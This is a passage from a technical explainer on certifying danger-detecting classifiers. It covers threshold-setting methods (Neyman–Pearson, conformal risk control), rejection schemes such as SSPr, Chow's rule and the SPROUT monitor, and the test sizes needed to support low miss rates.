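The main obstacle is often a shortage of examples. Tong and colleagues applied their method to data from a project that forecasts state-led mass killings, where only 60 of the 6,365 observations came before a mass killing. Half of those 60 have to be used to train the model, which leaves 30 to set the threshold. Thirty cases are too few to guarantee a miss rate below about 7%, even at 90% confidence. With the best of the three models they tried, they considered a 20% cap on the miss rate reasonable if political scientists wanted a false-alarm rate of at most 40%.

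A threshold can be less reliable than it appears if the rule for setting it ignores the number of examples. In *When to Accept Automated Predictions and When to Defer to Human Judgment?*, Sikar, Garcez and colleagues (2024) measure how far a network's output is from the typical output for its predicted class. They accept a prediction only if it is closer than every wrong prediction in their data, and say predictions should be 100% accurate at that point. Setting a threshold at the lowest score among known dangers uses the same idea. If the limit is based on 99 wrong predictions, the next wrong prediction still has a 1% chance of being closer than all of them, and so being accepted.

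The Neyman–Pearson method uses only the order of the scores, so they don't need to be calibrated. If a developer applies temperature scaling, the held-out scores and the threshold change but keep the same order, so every predicted label is unchanged.

However, the method produces a threshold even for a useless model. If the scores were random numbers, the lowest of 299 would be close to the bottom of the range, so the detector would label almost everything dangerous and miss very few dangers. The developer still has to measure the false-alarm rate at the chosen threshold and decide whether it is acceptable for the system.

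### On average, or for this threshold?

Conformal risk control is a similar method with a weaker guarantee. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, choose the least cautious threshold that satisfies

n/(n + 1) × average loss on the held-out cases + B/(n + 1) ≤ α

where B is the largest possible loss on one case. If a miss counts as 1 and a detection as 0, the rule becomes

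(held-out misses + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The method in effect counts the next danger as a miss in advance. With a cap of 1%, 99 positives are enough if none is missed, because (0 + 1)/100 is exactly 1%. The proof relies on symmetry. If the next danger is drawn in the same way as the 99 before it, it has a 1 in 100 chance of having the lowest score of the 100.

That 1% is an average over all the sets of 99 positives that the developer might have collected. The developer has only one set, and the threshold from it has a fixed miss rate. There is a 37% chance (0.99⁹⁹) that this rate is above 1%, and a 14% chance that it is above 2%.

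The table compares the two rules for a cap of 1%. The Neyman–Pearson rule uses 95% confidence.

| Held-out positives | Neyman–Pearson threshold | Its average miss rate | Conformal threshold | Chance that the conformal threshold breaks the cap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99 | Not possible | – | Lowest score | 37% |
| 299 | Lowest score | 0.33% | 3rd lowest | 42% |
| 1,000 | 5th lowest | 0.50% | 10th lowest | 46% |
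| 10,000 | 84th lowest | 0.84% | 100th lowest | 49% |

The last column rises because the conformal rule targets a miss rate equal to the cap, and with more data the true miss rate gets closer to it, slightly above or below. With 10,000 positives, the true miss rate will rarely exceed 1.2%, so the two rules differ little in practice. With 99 or 299 positives, they differ a lot. The Neyman–Pearson rule then keeps the miss rate far below the cap, which causes extra false alarms.

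A guarantee that holds on average is reasonable when a supplier calibrates hundreds of detectors separately and cares about the total number of misses. But people near a level crossing depend on that crossing's threshold, and better thresholds at other crossings don't protect them. For a single safety function, the high-probability guarantee is the right one.

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested their rule on images of the gut, where a network marks the pixels that belong to a polyp. They capped the average share of polyp pixels missed at 10% and used 1,000 images to choose the threshold. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the share missed averaged 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. The average met the cap, but with that much spread, a large minority of the splits must have exceeded it. Because the loss counts pixels, a network that missed the edge of every polyp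 could also have the same score as one that missed every tenth polyp entirely, though a doctor would much prefer the first.

Conformal risk control also requires that the loss never increase as the threshold becomes more cautious. Loss from misses alone meets this condition, but the combined loss from misses and false alarms does not, because beyond some point a more cautious threshold adds more loss from false alarms than it removes from misses. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the rule can then exceed the cap by almost any amount. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) attributes this failure to a lack of stability. When the loss meets the condition, adding one more case can move the chosen threshold only in a predictable direction, which is why the guarantee holds.

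### What the guarantees assume

Both methods work with any model and any distribution of inputs, but they do make demands on the held-out dangers.

The cases must be independent of one another for the high-probability guarantee to hold. Conformal risk control needs only exchangeability, which means that the order in which the cases arrive carries no information. Pictures of the same runway sign are not independent, so at twelve pictures per sign, 299 pictures might represent only 25 signs. Developers can instead apply the rule to whole signs. Pai's system confirms a sign if at least 6 of 12 images score above the threshold, which is the same as requiring the sixth-highest score to be above it. The developer can record that sixth-highest score for each of 299 signs and set the threshold at the lowest of them. The resulting guarantee covers clustered misses because each sign counts once, however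 its images are related.

The held-out dangers must also come from the same population as the dangers in service. This is hard to ensure even if conditions never change, because an annotator may overlook a person who is barely visible in a picture and leave that picture out of the positive set. The classifier would probably score these cases lowest, so omitting them would make the threshold too high. An independent record of who was on the track, for example from a second sensor, would reduce this problem.

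The cap applies to dangers as a whole, so it doesn't protect a small group such as wheelchair users. A developer who wants the same guarantee for each group needs 299 positives from each, and the lowest of the resulting thresholds would satisfy the cap for all of them.

### Before the final test and after retraining

The developer should fix the threshold before the final test and not change it afterwards. Otherwise the test measures how well the threshold fits the test data. Suppose a test set contains 30 dangers and the developer, having seen their scores, sets the threshold at the lowest one. The test will show no misses, whatever the model. The true miss rate of such a threshold averages 1 in 31, or about 3%.

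Trying many models causes a less obvious version of the same problem. Suppose a team trains 20 models, sets each threshold by the Neyman–Pearson rule, and keeps the model with the fewest false alarms. Each threshold has at most a 5% chance of breaking the cap. But a threshold that is too high by accident also produces fewer false alarms, so the team is more likely to pick a model with such a threshold. If the 20 chances were independent and each was 5%, there would be a 64% chance that at least one threshold breaks the cap. The team should choose the model first and then set its threshold on dangers that were not used to choose it.

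Since the threshold comes with its own guarantee, a final test may seem redundant. It isn't, because the guarantee depends on assumptions that only fresh data can check. If the test shows too many misses, the developer can lower the threshold, but the test cases have then become calibration data, and the next test needs new ones. (How many dangers a final test needs is a separate calculation.)

The threshold has to be set again after retraining, because the new model gives different scores to the same images. Suppose the old threshold was 0.02, the lowest score among 299 positives. A retrained model might separate the classes better but give lower scores overall, so that 12 of the same 299 people now score below 0.02. At the old threshold, it would miss those 12 people, or 4%. The same can happen after any change that affects the scores, such as a new camera, stronger image compression or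 a new temperature.

Developers will also be tempted to add the held-out dangerous examples to the new training set, because such examples are scarce and the lowest-scoring ones are the most instructive. A threshold set on those examples would then lose its guarantee. The model has learned from them and will probably score them higher than dangerous examples it has never seen, so the threshold would be too high. A team that plans to retrain every year therefore has to keep collecting dangerous examples and reserve enough of them each time to set and test the threshold.

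## Can the predictions most likely to be wrong be withheld?

A classifier with a single threshold labels every case, including those that score just above or below the threshold. Engineers can instead let it withhold a label when the prediction is too uncertain and pass the case to a fallback, such as a second sensor or a procedure that stops the machine. This is called rejection. It can lower the miss rate without retraining the model, as long as the rejected cases include most of the misses and few of the correct labels.

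### Where misses fall on the score scale

Gharib and colleagues argue that engineers should look at the scores of the misses as well as their number. They compare two hypothetical detectors, each tested on 76 cases. Both detectors label a case negative if its score is between 7 and 9, and positive otherwise. Each has 65 true positives, 4 true negatives, 4 false alarms and 3 misses, so they have the same accuracy, recall and F1, and differ only in the scores of the cases they label negative.

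| Score | Detector A: negative labels | Of these, misses | Detector B: negative labels | Of these, misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 8 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 9 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If engineers withhold every detector B label with a score of 7, they remove all three misses and lose one correct label. To remove detector A's misses, they have to withhold all seven of its negative labels, including four correct ones, so detector A can then never report that a case is harmless.

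Gharib and colleagues call the predictions in the withheld zone "not sufficiently safe". They draw the zone with a greedy algorithm, which takes the best available step each time without looking ahead:

1. Set a limit on the share of misses that may remain.
2. Count the misses outside the zone and divide by the number of all predictions.
3. If the result is above the limit, compare the misses at the lowest and at the highest score still outside the zone. Add whichever group lowers the result more. Correct negative labels with the same scores, or with scores between those of withheld misses, go into the zone too.
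4. Repeat until the result is within the limit.

Positive labels always stay outside the zone, on the assumption that a false alarm doesn't directly endanger anyone. The sufficiently safe prediction rate (SSPr) is then

SSPr = predictions outside the zone / all predictions

With a 1% limit, neither detector may keep even one miss in 76 predictions. Detector B's SSPr is 94.7% (72/76), and detector A's is 90.8% (69/76). The algorithm fits the zone to known misses, so engineers have to measure the remaining miss rate on new cases, as they do after choosing a threshold.

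### The test on intrusion data

In the example application, a detector watches the messages on a car's internal network for signs of an attack, because an attacker who gets in could brake or steer the car. Gharib and colleagues applied 12 unsupervised detectors, which learn from data without labels, to 9 public data sets of computer network traffic, giving 108 cases. They set the limit on remaining misses to 0.01.

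The SSPr was above 90% in 43 of the 108 cases, and Gharib and colleagues conclude that these detectors could potentially be used in the car. They then checked how many of the 43 also ranked among the best 43 by a conventional metric.

| Metric | Cases shared with the 43 |
| --- | --- |
| Recall | 36 |
| F2 (like F1, but with more weight on recall) | 18 |
| F1 | 14 |
| Precision | 10 |
| Area under the ROC curve | 10 |
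| Accuracy | 6 |
| False-alarm rate | 4 |

Two random selections of 43 cases out of 108 would share about 17 cases. Choosing detectors by accuracy is therefore worse than choosing at random if the aim is a high SSPr. This is partly because SSPr counts every positive label as safe, so a detector that raises many false alarms scores well on SSPr and badly on accuracy.

SSPr does add something to recall. On one data set, a detector called an isolation forest had a recall of 99.2%, but the method withheld 30.9% of its predictions because the few misses had the same scores as many correct negative labels. Two other detectors show the effect even more clearly:

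- ODIN missed 1,971 attacks in 100,000 predictions, or 1.97%. The misses were scattered across the whole range of negative scores, so the method withheld every negative label, 48.7% of all predictions.
- LOF, on different data, missed attacks in 6.58% of its predictions. Most of these misses had similar scores, and the method withheld less than 10% of the predictions.

After rejection, the classifier can still clear harmless traffic with LOF but not with ODIN, even though ODIN leaves fewer than a third as many misses.

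### Useless detectors with a perfect SSPr

One of the 108 detectors labelled everything as an attack. It missed no attacks, so its SSPr was 100%, although its accuracy was 31%. Another detector had the same SSPr on the same data and an accuracy of 99.3%. Gharib and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend using SSPr together with conventional metrics.

A less obvious problem is that the algorithm divides misses by all predictions. The 1% limit comes from a safety case for a function in low-demand mode, so it should apply to misses per attack. If one record in 1,000 belongs to an attack, a program that labels everything negative has misses in only 0.1% of its predictions. This is below the limit, so the algorithm withholds nothing and the program gets an SSPr of 100%. To keep misses to 1% of attack records at that prevalence, the limit per prediction would have to be 0.001%.

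The experiment also seems to have used a much stricter limit than 1%. On one data set, ODIN's misses were only 0.8% of its predictions, so with a 1% limit the method should have withheld nothing, but it withheld half. The isolation forest missed 0.8% of attacks, so its misses were at most 0.8% of all predictions, yet the method withheld 30.9%. The software probably compared a percentage with the number 0.01, which made the real limit 0.01%, or one miss in 10,000 predictions. With a 1% limit, both detectors would have had an SSPr of 100%, so at least 45 cases would have passed instead of 43.

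These two problems partly cancel out. If more than 1% of records belong to attacks, a detector limited to one miss in 10,000 predictions must miss fewer than 1% of attack records, which is stricter than the safety case requires. In a real car, attacks are probably much rarer. If one record in 10,000 belonged to an attack, a detector could miss every attack and still meet that limit.

Dividing the remaining misses by the number of dangers would solve this. Developers should also report the false-alarm rate and the share of harmless cases that the method withholds, because SSPr can be high even when either of these is poor.

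### Chow's rule

SSPr doesn't tell an engineer how large the rejection zone should be. Chow's rule, named after C. K. Chow, does this by adding rejection, with its own cost C_R, to Elkan's comparison of expected costs. If p is the probability of danger, rejection is the cheapest of the three options when

C_R / C_FN < p < 1 − C_R / C_FP

Suppose a railway assigns a loss of 1,000 to a missed hazard and 1 to a needless emergency stop. When the classifier rejects a case, the train slows down while a second sensor checks the track, and the delay has a loss of 0.05. The rule then rejects every case in which the probability of a hazard is between 0.00005 and 0.95. Without rejection, the train would brake when the probability exceeded about 0.001 and otherwise continue.

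The upper limit of 0.95 is too high because this calculation assumes the second sensor never makes a mistake. If the sensor misses 1% of people, the expected cost of a rejection becomes 0.05 + p × 0.01 × 1,000, or 0.05 + 10p. The table shows the expected cost of each option at four probabilities.

| Probability of a person | Carry on | Brake | Slow down and look again | Cheapest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
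| 0.00001 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.05 | Carry on |
| 0.001 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.06 | Look again |
| 0.05 | 50 | 0.95 | 0.55 | Look again |
| 0.2 | 200 | 0.80 | 2.05 | Brake |

With this sensor, the rejection zone ends at a probability of about 0.086. Above that, the risk that the second look misses a person outweighs the harm of a needless stop.

The rule also implies that rejection is useful only if there is a third response that is less disruptive than a false alarm and safer than carrying on. If the train can only respond to a rejected case with an emergency stop, rejection has the same effect as a positive label, and engineers could get the same result by lowering the threshold. The same is true of the withheld zone in the car if the car treats every withheld prediction as an attack.

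Chow's rule requires scores that are calibrated at even lower probabilities than an ordinary threshold does. In this example, the rejection zone starts at a twentieth of the threshold that would be used without rejection.

### Fail-controlled classifiers

Zoppi, Khokhar and colleagues, in *Fail-Controlled Classifiers*, treat rejection as part of the system's design. A fail-controlled classifier gives a correct label, a wrong label or no label, and ideally it gives no label exactly when the label would have been wrong. They describe five ways to build one:

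- An input check examines the case itself, for example for noise or for values unlike those in the training data.
- An output check examines the classifier's probabilities and rejects the case if the highest one is too low.
- A safety wrapper combines checks on the input and the output, and can also use the model's internal calculations.
- A watchdog timer rejects a label that arrives unusually early or late.
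- A self-checking classifier calculates its own measure of trust while it classifies.

They tested the first three on data about network attacks, equipment failures and software errors. To simulate unforeseen dangers, they removed some types of attack, failure or error from the training data but kept them in the test data. The table gives the results for a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. The first number in each cell is the share of wrong labels that the check caught. The second is the share of all predictions that were correct labels lost to the check.

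| Check | Network attacks (12.3% wrong) | Equipment failures (12.6% wrong) | Software errors (6.3% wrong) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Output check, fixed cut-off of 0.8 | 0.2% / 0.1% | 0.03% / 0.05% | 11% / 1.9% |
| Output check, cut-off set to reject about 15% | 68% / 1.3% | 9% / 2.7% | 28% / 8.3% |
| Input check with a decision tree | 81% / 13% | 99% / 0.1% | 60% / 4.1% |
| Wrapper combining the two checks above | 82% / 14% | 99% / 2.8% | 74% / 12% |

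No check is best on all three data sets. The input check is almost perfect for equipment failures, but for network attacks it loses ten times as many correct labels as the adjusted output check. Adding the output check to it barely helps there and loses another percentage point of correct labels.

The same fixed cut-off can also reject very different shares of predictions from different models. On the network data, the cut-off of 0.8 rejected 0.12% of the random forest's predictions and 62% of a logistic regression's. It caught 93% of the regression's errors, but 39% of all the regression's predictions were correct and were rejected too.

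These figures combine misses and false alarms, which is risky for a danger detector. In the base-rate example, the classifier made 9,990 false alarms and 10 misses in a million cases. A check that rejected every false alarm but no misses would catch 99.9% of the errors without changing the miss rate. Before relying on rejection, developers need to know what share of the misses it catches.

### Confident errors

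The fixed cut-off caught almost none of the random forest's errors on the first two data sets because the forest was nearly always confident when it was wrong. Oil leaks, for example, were missing from the training data for equipment failures and made up 12% of the test data. The forest got 12.6% of the labels wrong, so it probably labelled nearly all the oil leaks as normal operation and gave that label a probability above 0.8.

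No rule based only on the score can catch errors like these without rejecting many correct labels, since the errors and the correct labels have the same scores. Chow's rule fails too, because it uses the score as the probability of danger. If the score for an oil leak is close to zero, carrying on will have the lowest expected loss under the rule.

Confidence can even rise as inputs become less like the training data. Zoppi and colleagues quote an earlier finding by Hein and colleagues that a common kind of neural network is almost always highly confident far from its training data. Such a network is made of linear pieces, so as an input moves further in one direction, the logit eventually grows in proportion to the distance. If the logit grows from 2 to 10, for example, the score rises from 0.88 to 0.99995, even though the training data contained nothing like the new input.

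Decision trees have a simpler version of this problem. By default, common software grows a tree until each end point contains training examples of only one class, so every score is 0 or 1. *Fail-Controlled Classifiers*, a 2025 study by Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues, tested an output check with a cut-off of 0.8 on a decision tree. The check rejected nothing on any of the three data sets, although the tree got 12.3% of the labels wrong on the network data.

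### Rejecting unfamiliar inputs

To catch confident errors, a check needs information that isn't in the score. One source is the input itself. Out-of-distribution detection looks for inputs unlike the training data, for example in one of these ways:

- It measures the distance from the new case to the nearest training examples, and rejects the case if the distance is too large.
- It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an input and then tries to rebuild it. An autoencoder learns to rebuild the kind of input it was trained on, so a large difference between the original and the rebuilt version suggests an unfamiliar input.
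- It uses a separate classifier trained to tell familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, like the decision tree in the experiments by Zoppi and colleagues.

That decision tree caught 99% of the errors on equipment failures, while the output check had missed nearly all of them. But such a classifier must be trained on examples of unfamiliar inputs, and Zoppi and colleagues don't say which examples they used. If these included oil leaks, the 99% is not evidence that the tree would catch errors on a kind of failure nobody has recorded.

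An unfamiliar input also doesn't always lead to a wrong label. In the 2025 study, the same input check rejected 22% of the network data whichever classifier came after it. When the classifier was a decision tree, the check caught 79% of the errors. When it was naive Bayes, the check caught only 6%, and about 93% of the rejected labels were correct. The check doesn't account for which inputs the classifier labels well, so developers have to test each combination of check and classifier.

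Classifiers can also make confident errors on familiar inputs. An image of a person half hidden behind a signal post on a clear day may resemble thousands of other clear-day images closely enough to pass an input check. If the classifier then confidently labels the track clear, the image will pass the output check too.

### SPROUT

*Design, framework and benchmark of safety monitors for black-box classifiers* (Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues, 2026) presents SPROUT, a safety monitor that combines several kinds of evidence. SPROUT is designed for classifiers whose internal workings are unknown. It needs only the classifier's inputs and outputs, some training data, and permission to run the classifier on further cases.

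For each prediction, SPROUT calculates a set of uncertainty measures. A second model, the adjudicator, uses them to predict whether the label is wrong, and SPROUT rejects the label if so. For labelled data in tables, the adjudicator is a random forest of 30 trees. It bases its decision on:

- the classifier's own output, such as its highest probability
- the input, such as the autoencoder's rebuilding error and the share of values outside their usual range
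- the opinions of other models, including groups of classifiers and decision trees that each learned from part of the data
- the labels that the classifier gives to the 19 most similar training examples
- how uncertain a simple statistical model (naive Bayes) is about the same case

Khokhar and colleagues trained the adjudicator on 26 data sets about network attacks, faked biometric data, hardware failures and connected devices. They ran nine classifiers on each, which produced more than 13 million predictions that they could mark as right or wrong. They then tested SPROUT on five other data sets, and repeated the procedure with five different choices of test sets. The adjudicator's only inputs are the uncertainty measures, so an engineer can use it for a new task without retraining it, although the models that compute the measures must still be trained on the new data.

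The results vary a lot between tasks:

- On one set of network data, a logistic regression got 22.63% of the labels wrong. SPROUT rejected 22.64% of the predictions and caught every error, so it lost only about one correct label in 10,000 predictions.
- An image classifier called AlexNet got 16.7% of its labels wrong on pictures of food. With SPROUT, 3.3% of the predictions were still wrong and reached the system, so the monitor had caught about 80% of the errors.
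- On pictures of flowers and faces, SPROUT caught only a small part of the errors.
- For unsupervised detectors, SPROUT caught at least half.

For the neural network TabNet, the monitor's rejection rate was about equal to the network's original error rate, but many errors still got through. When the two rates are equal, the monitor must have rejected exactly as many correct predictions as the number of errors it let through. A rejection rate that matches the error rate is therefore no evidence that the monitor is rejecting the right cases.

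Measures based on other models' predictions account for about 87% of the total importance in the adjudicator, and those based on the classifier's own output for only about 6%. SPROUT therefore works mostly by checking the classifier against other models. This should help with errors that one model makes confidently and others don't. But if all the models were trained on the same data, and it included no oil leaks, they may all classify a leak as normal. Khokhar and colleagues describe no test in which they removed a type of danger from the training data, so their results don't show how SPROUT would perform in the experiment where the output check failed. They write that rejecting overconfident predictions on unknown inputs is still an open problem.

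SPROUT also makes classification take about four times as long for labelled data in tables and about five times as long for images. Pai's sign detector has to process about ten images per second, which leaves about 100 milliseconds for each. A network that needed 25 milliseconds by itself would take about 125 milliseconds with SPROUT, so it could no longer keep up with the camera.

### Trying another classifier first

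A system can also send a rejected case to another classifier. Khokhar and colleagues call a chain of such classifiers "recovery blocks", a term from conventional software. Each classifier answers only when it is confident and otherwise passes the case to the next, so the system rejects a case only if every classifier does. In their experiments, recovery blocks were the better choice when accuracy mattered most, and input checks were a good choice when the system could tolerate more rejections.

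They recommend putting the classifier that makes the fewest errors on the cases it answers first, even if it rejects a lot, and those that rarely reject at the end. This reduces the number of unanswered cases, but the last classifier gets the hardest ones. Suppose the first classifier answers 80% of cases and gets 0.1% of those wrong, while the second answers all the rest and gets 5% wrong. Together they get 1.08% of all cases wrong, and the second classifier makes more than nine in ten of those errors. Its error rate on ordinary cases would be misleading, so developers have to test it on the cases that the first classifier rejects.

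Another option is to run several classifiers and accept a label only if enough of them agree. A wrong label will still be accepted if enough of them get the case wrong, so the benefit depends on how often their errors coincide.

### Where rejected cases go

Any safety benefit depends on what the system does after a rejection. Under Pai's rule of 6 detections in 12 images, a rejection can have no effect. If the system rejects an image instead of labelling it "no sign", and the software counts a rejection as no detection, the number of detections stays the same and the system still misses the sign. The software would need a separate rule for rejections, such as warning the pilot after several in a row.

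Khokhar and colleagues explain in their paper on fail-controlled classifiers that what a system can do when its classifier withholds a prediction depends on the vehicle. A car that reads traffic signs can reject an occasional image, provided that it recognises the sign early enough to react. If it rejects an image while looking for pedestrians, it may have to brake hard. Railway equipment is often designed to receive a message from each component at regular intervals, and to treat a component as faulty if it sends none for several cycles. A classifier that sometimes gives no answer fits well into such a system, because repeated rejections lead to a safe state. An aircraft in flight can't stop, so it needs another way to continue safely.

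Even a low rejection rate can be too high if each rejection causes an emergency stop. If a camera takes ten images per second and the classifier rejects 1% of them, there are 360 rejections an hour. A train could wait for, say, five rejections in a row before it reacts, but at ten images per second that uses up half a second of the time it has to brake. If a second look takes one second, an aircraft taxiing at 15.4 metres per second covers about 15 of the 19 metres that Pai allows for detecting a sign.

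Rejections can cluster, as misses do. If a detector rejects 1% of its images over a year, nearly all of those rejections might come from a few foggy days on which it rejects almost everything. On those days, the second sensor or the human reviewer has to do almost all of the detection in the same fog. The operator therefore needs to know the rejection rate in the worst conditions as well as the average, and has to decide whether trains should run when the classifier is rejecting most images.

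## How much testing supports a claimed error rate?

Once a developer has fixed the model, the threshold and any rule for rejecting cases, testers can check the detector against its limit on misses. The number of test cases they need depends mainly on how low that limit is.

### Dangers detected without a miss

The calculation that gave 299 held-out dangers for setting a threshold also gives the size of the final test. If a detector misses a share p of all dangers, the chance that it detects n independent ones without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the miss rate is at most p, testers need the smallest n for which

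(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

which is roughly 3/p. The four rates in the table are the upper limits of SIL 1 to SIL 4 in low-demand mode.

| Claimed miss rate | SIL with this upper limit | Dangers needed if none is missed | Dangers needed if one is missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | SIL 1 | 29 | 46 |
| 0.01 | SIL 2 | 299 | 473 |
| 0.001 | SIL 3 | 2,995 | 4,742 |
| 0.0001 | SIL 4 | 29,956 | 47,437 |

The SIL limits apply to the complete safety function, so the classifier's own limit has to be lower and its test somewhat larger.

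The last column comes from adding the chance of exactly one miss:

(1 − p)ⁿ + n × p × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05

Allowing one miss raises the number of dangers the test needs by nearly 60%, and allowing two raises it to about 6.3/p. Testers should decide how many misses they will accept before they start. If they plan to test 299 dangers but extend the test to 473 after seeing one miss, a detector that misses 1% of dangers has a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%.

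A test that allows no misses also fails many good detectors. A detector that misses 0.2% of dangers, a fifth of the 1% limit, has only a 55% chance of detecting all 299. With 1,000 dangers, testers can allow four misses and still claim a miss rate below 1%, and the same detector would pass about 95% of the time.

Only dangerous cases count towards n. If one case in 1,000 is dangerous, testers need about 299,000 cases to collect 299 dangerous ones. On a railway line where ten people a year are on the track ahead of a train, collecting 299 such cases would take about 30 years.

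### Assuming less or assuming more

Pai calculates a much larger test set for the runway-sign detector, using Hoeffding's inequality. This holds for any bounded quantity, whatever its distribution:

number of samples ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Here ε is the largest acceptable gap between the measured and the true miss rate, and δ is the largest acceptable chance that the gap exceeds ε. Pai sets ε to 0.012, half the distance between the required miss rate of 10% per image and the 12.4% at which the calculated system failure rate reaches its limit. With δ at 0.001, the test requires 26,393 independent images. With δ at 0.05, it would require 12,809.

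Pai calls the figure a pessimistic worst case and suggests that a normal approximation could reduce it. With the same ε and δ, that approximation gives about 8,200 images. Hoeffding's inequality is pessimistic because it allows for results as variable as fair coin tosses, and results with a 12.4% miss rate vary much less.

The difference is large at low miss rates. To support a limit of 0.0001 after a test without misses, a one-sided Hoeffding bound needs about 150 million dangers, compared with 29,956 in the table. Like the Hoeffding bound, the simple count assumes nothing about the distribution of the images, and it uses only the fact that each result is a detection or a miss.

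*Failure On Demand Analysis in the Case of Score Based Binary Classifiers* (Günther and Liggesmeyer, 2023) reduces the number of test cases needed by assuming that the scores of dangerous cases follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. If the threshold is zero, the miss rate is Φ(−μ/σ), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. Testers estimate μ and σ from the scores and allow for the error in both estimates. If μ is three times σ, for example, the estimated miss rate before that allowance is 0.13%, even if none of the test cases was a miss.

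In one of their simulations, the method gave an upper bound of 12.3% from 150 test cases and 7.9% from 300. The detector missed 6.0% and 5.3% of those cases, and calculating directly from the number of misses gives 95% upper limits of about 10% and 8%. Assuming a normal distribution therefore didn't meaningfully improve the bound here. It could help more at low miss rates, where there are few misses to count, but the result then depends on the far end of the distribution, where the testers have hardly any data.

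Suppose 1% of people on a track are half hidden and all get very low scores. A sample of 150 people has a 22% chance of containing none of them. The scores in such a sample might pass a normality test, and the formula could then give a miss rate far below 1%. When Günther and Liggesmeyer applied their method to breast cancer data, the scores of malignant cases passed a normality test but those of benign cases did not. They acknowledge that their bound is an estimate without a mathematical guarantee.

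### What reduces the value of a test case

The count assumes independent cases, and successive images of one danger are far from independent. A common correction for m images with correlation ρ between their results is

effective number of images = m / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Twelve images with a correlation of 0.9 provide as much information as 12/10.9, or about 1.1, independent images. At a correlation of 0.5, they provide as much as about 1.8. Testers would need about 2,200 approaches to get Pai's 26,393 images if the twelve images in each approach were independent, but about 24,000 approaches if the correlation were 0.9.

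Testers can avoid the problem by counting each approach once, as a detection or a miss, but results from different approaches can also be correlated. Suppose they make 300 approaches over 30 days, ten a day, and the shared weather gives results from the same day a correlation of 0.2. The 300 approaches are then equivalent to about 107 independent ones, which supports an upper limit of 2.8% on the miss rate instead of 1%. The correction is only a rough guide, because testers rarely know the correlation and can't estimate it from a test without misses.

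Wrong labels can make a detector look better or worse than it is. If annotators overlook 1% of the people in the test images, probably the hardest ones to detect, even 2,995 detections without a miss would not support a claimed miss rate below 0.1%. If one in 1,000 images labeled dangerous is actually harmless, a perfect detector has only a 5% chance of getting through 2,995 of them without an apparent miss.

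Testers will naturally recheck the labels of apparent misses. If they recheck only those, they correct the label errors that count against the detector and leave the ones that count in its favour.

Repeated testing gives a bad detector more chances to pass. If a team tests five versions in turn, and each misses 1% of dangers, there is a 22% chance that at least one detects all 299 dangers in its test. This is true even if the team collects new dangers for each test. To keep the total chance at 5%, the team could test each version on 459 dangers, which gives each a 1% chance of passing.

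Reusing the same dangers is worse, especially if developers have added the missed images to the training data. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) describes a related problem in conventional software, where a repair can introduce a new fault. Engineers must run the repaired program for a long time without a failure before they can be confident that the repair didn't introduce one. Retraining can change a network's response to every input, so the evidence from the old version counts for even less.

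The mix of test cases must also roughly match the mix in service. Suppose that 20% of dangers occur at night but only 5% of the 299 test cases do. That is about 15 night cases, and detecting all 15 is consistent with a night-time miss rate of 18%. If the detector missed nobody by day, its overall miss rate could still be 3.6%. Testers can include more night cases, but then they have to report the night and day results separately or weight them by how often each condition occurs in service.

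Simulated dangers are easy to produce, and for some accidents they may be the only test cases available. But a simulated danger counts as much as a real one only if the classifier is as likely to miss it. If 149 of the 299 dangers were simulated and turned out to be easier to detect than real ones, the 150 real cases would support only a 2% limit on the miss rate.

### How low a rate can testing show?

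Testing takes far too long for the strictest targets. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system that is allowed a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ during a ten-hour mission. At that rate, its mean time to failure is about 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.14 million years. Testing one copy until it failed would take that long on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once until one failed would still take 114 years.

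A target of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour is not excessive. Littlewood and Strigini point out that at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. A large aircraft has many critical systems, so a much weaker target for each could lead to regular accidents.

Systems that handle few inputs are easier to test. Butler and Finelli calculate how long it would take to test to the same target if each test took a tenth of a second. The last column of the table gives the corresponding number of test cases.

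| Inputs in service | Expected test time | Test cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 a second | 1.14 million years | 3.6 × 10¹⁴ |
| 1 a minute | 1,900 years | 6 × 10¹¹ |
| 1 an hour | 31.7 years | 10 billion |
| 1 a day | 1.3 years | 420 million |
| 1 a month | 16 days | 14 million |

The test in the last row takes only 16 days, but a danger detector would need 14 million different dangers to fill them. A computer can run the tests quickly, but people have to find or stage the dangers and label them. Butler and Finelli call the times in the table optimistic, because systems with few inputs usually take longer to process each one.

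Extrapolating from a series of improving versions doesn't make the testing time practical. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from a program whose failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six successive corrections. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 corrections, but finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that later improvements take so long because common faults show up early, so the remaining ones are rare, hard to find and of little benefit to remove.

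Combining several programs doesn't avoid the problem either. If each program fails once in 100,000 hours and engineers assume that the programs fail independently, they will calculate a very low failure rate for the combination. But Butler and Finelli show that joint failures could be hundreds of times more frequent than calculated and still not occur in 100 years of testing.

These limits rule out some roles for a classifier. Testing alone can't justify using one as the only protection against a catastrophe in continuous flight control, where the failure rate must be no more than about 10⁻⁹ per hour. Most operators also couldn't do enough testing to justify one as the single channel on a driverless freight train. There it may miss at most 1.2 obstacles per million, and showing this requires about 2.5 million obstacles without a miss. One train that met two obstacles a day would need 3,400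 years. A thousand trains with drivers still on board could do it in about three and a half years, if someone recorded every obstacle and the classifier didn't change during that time.

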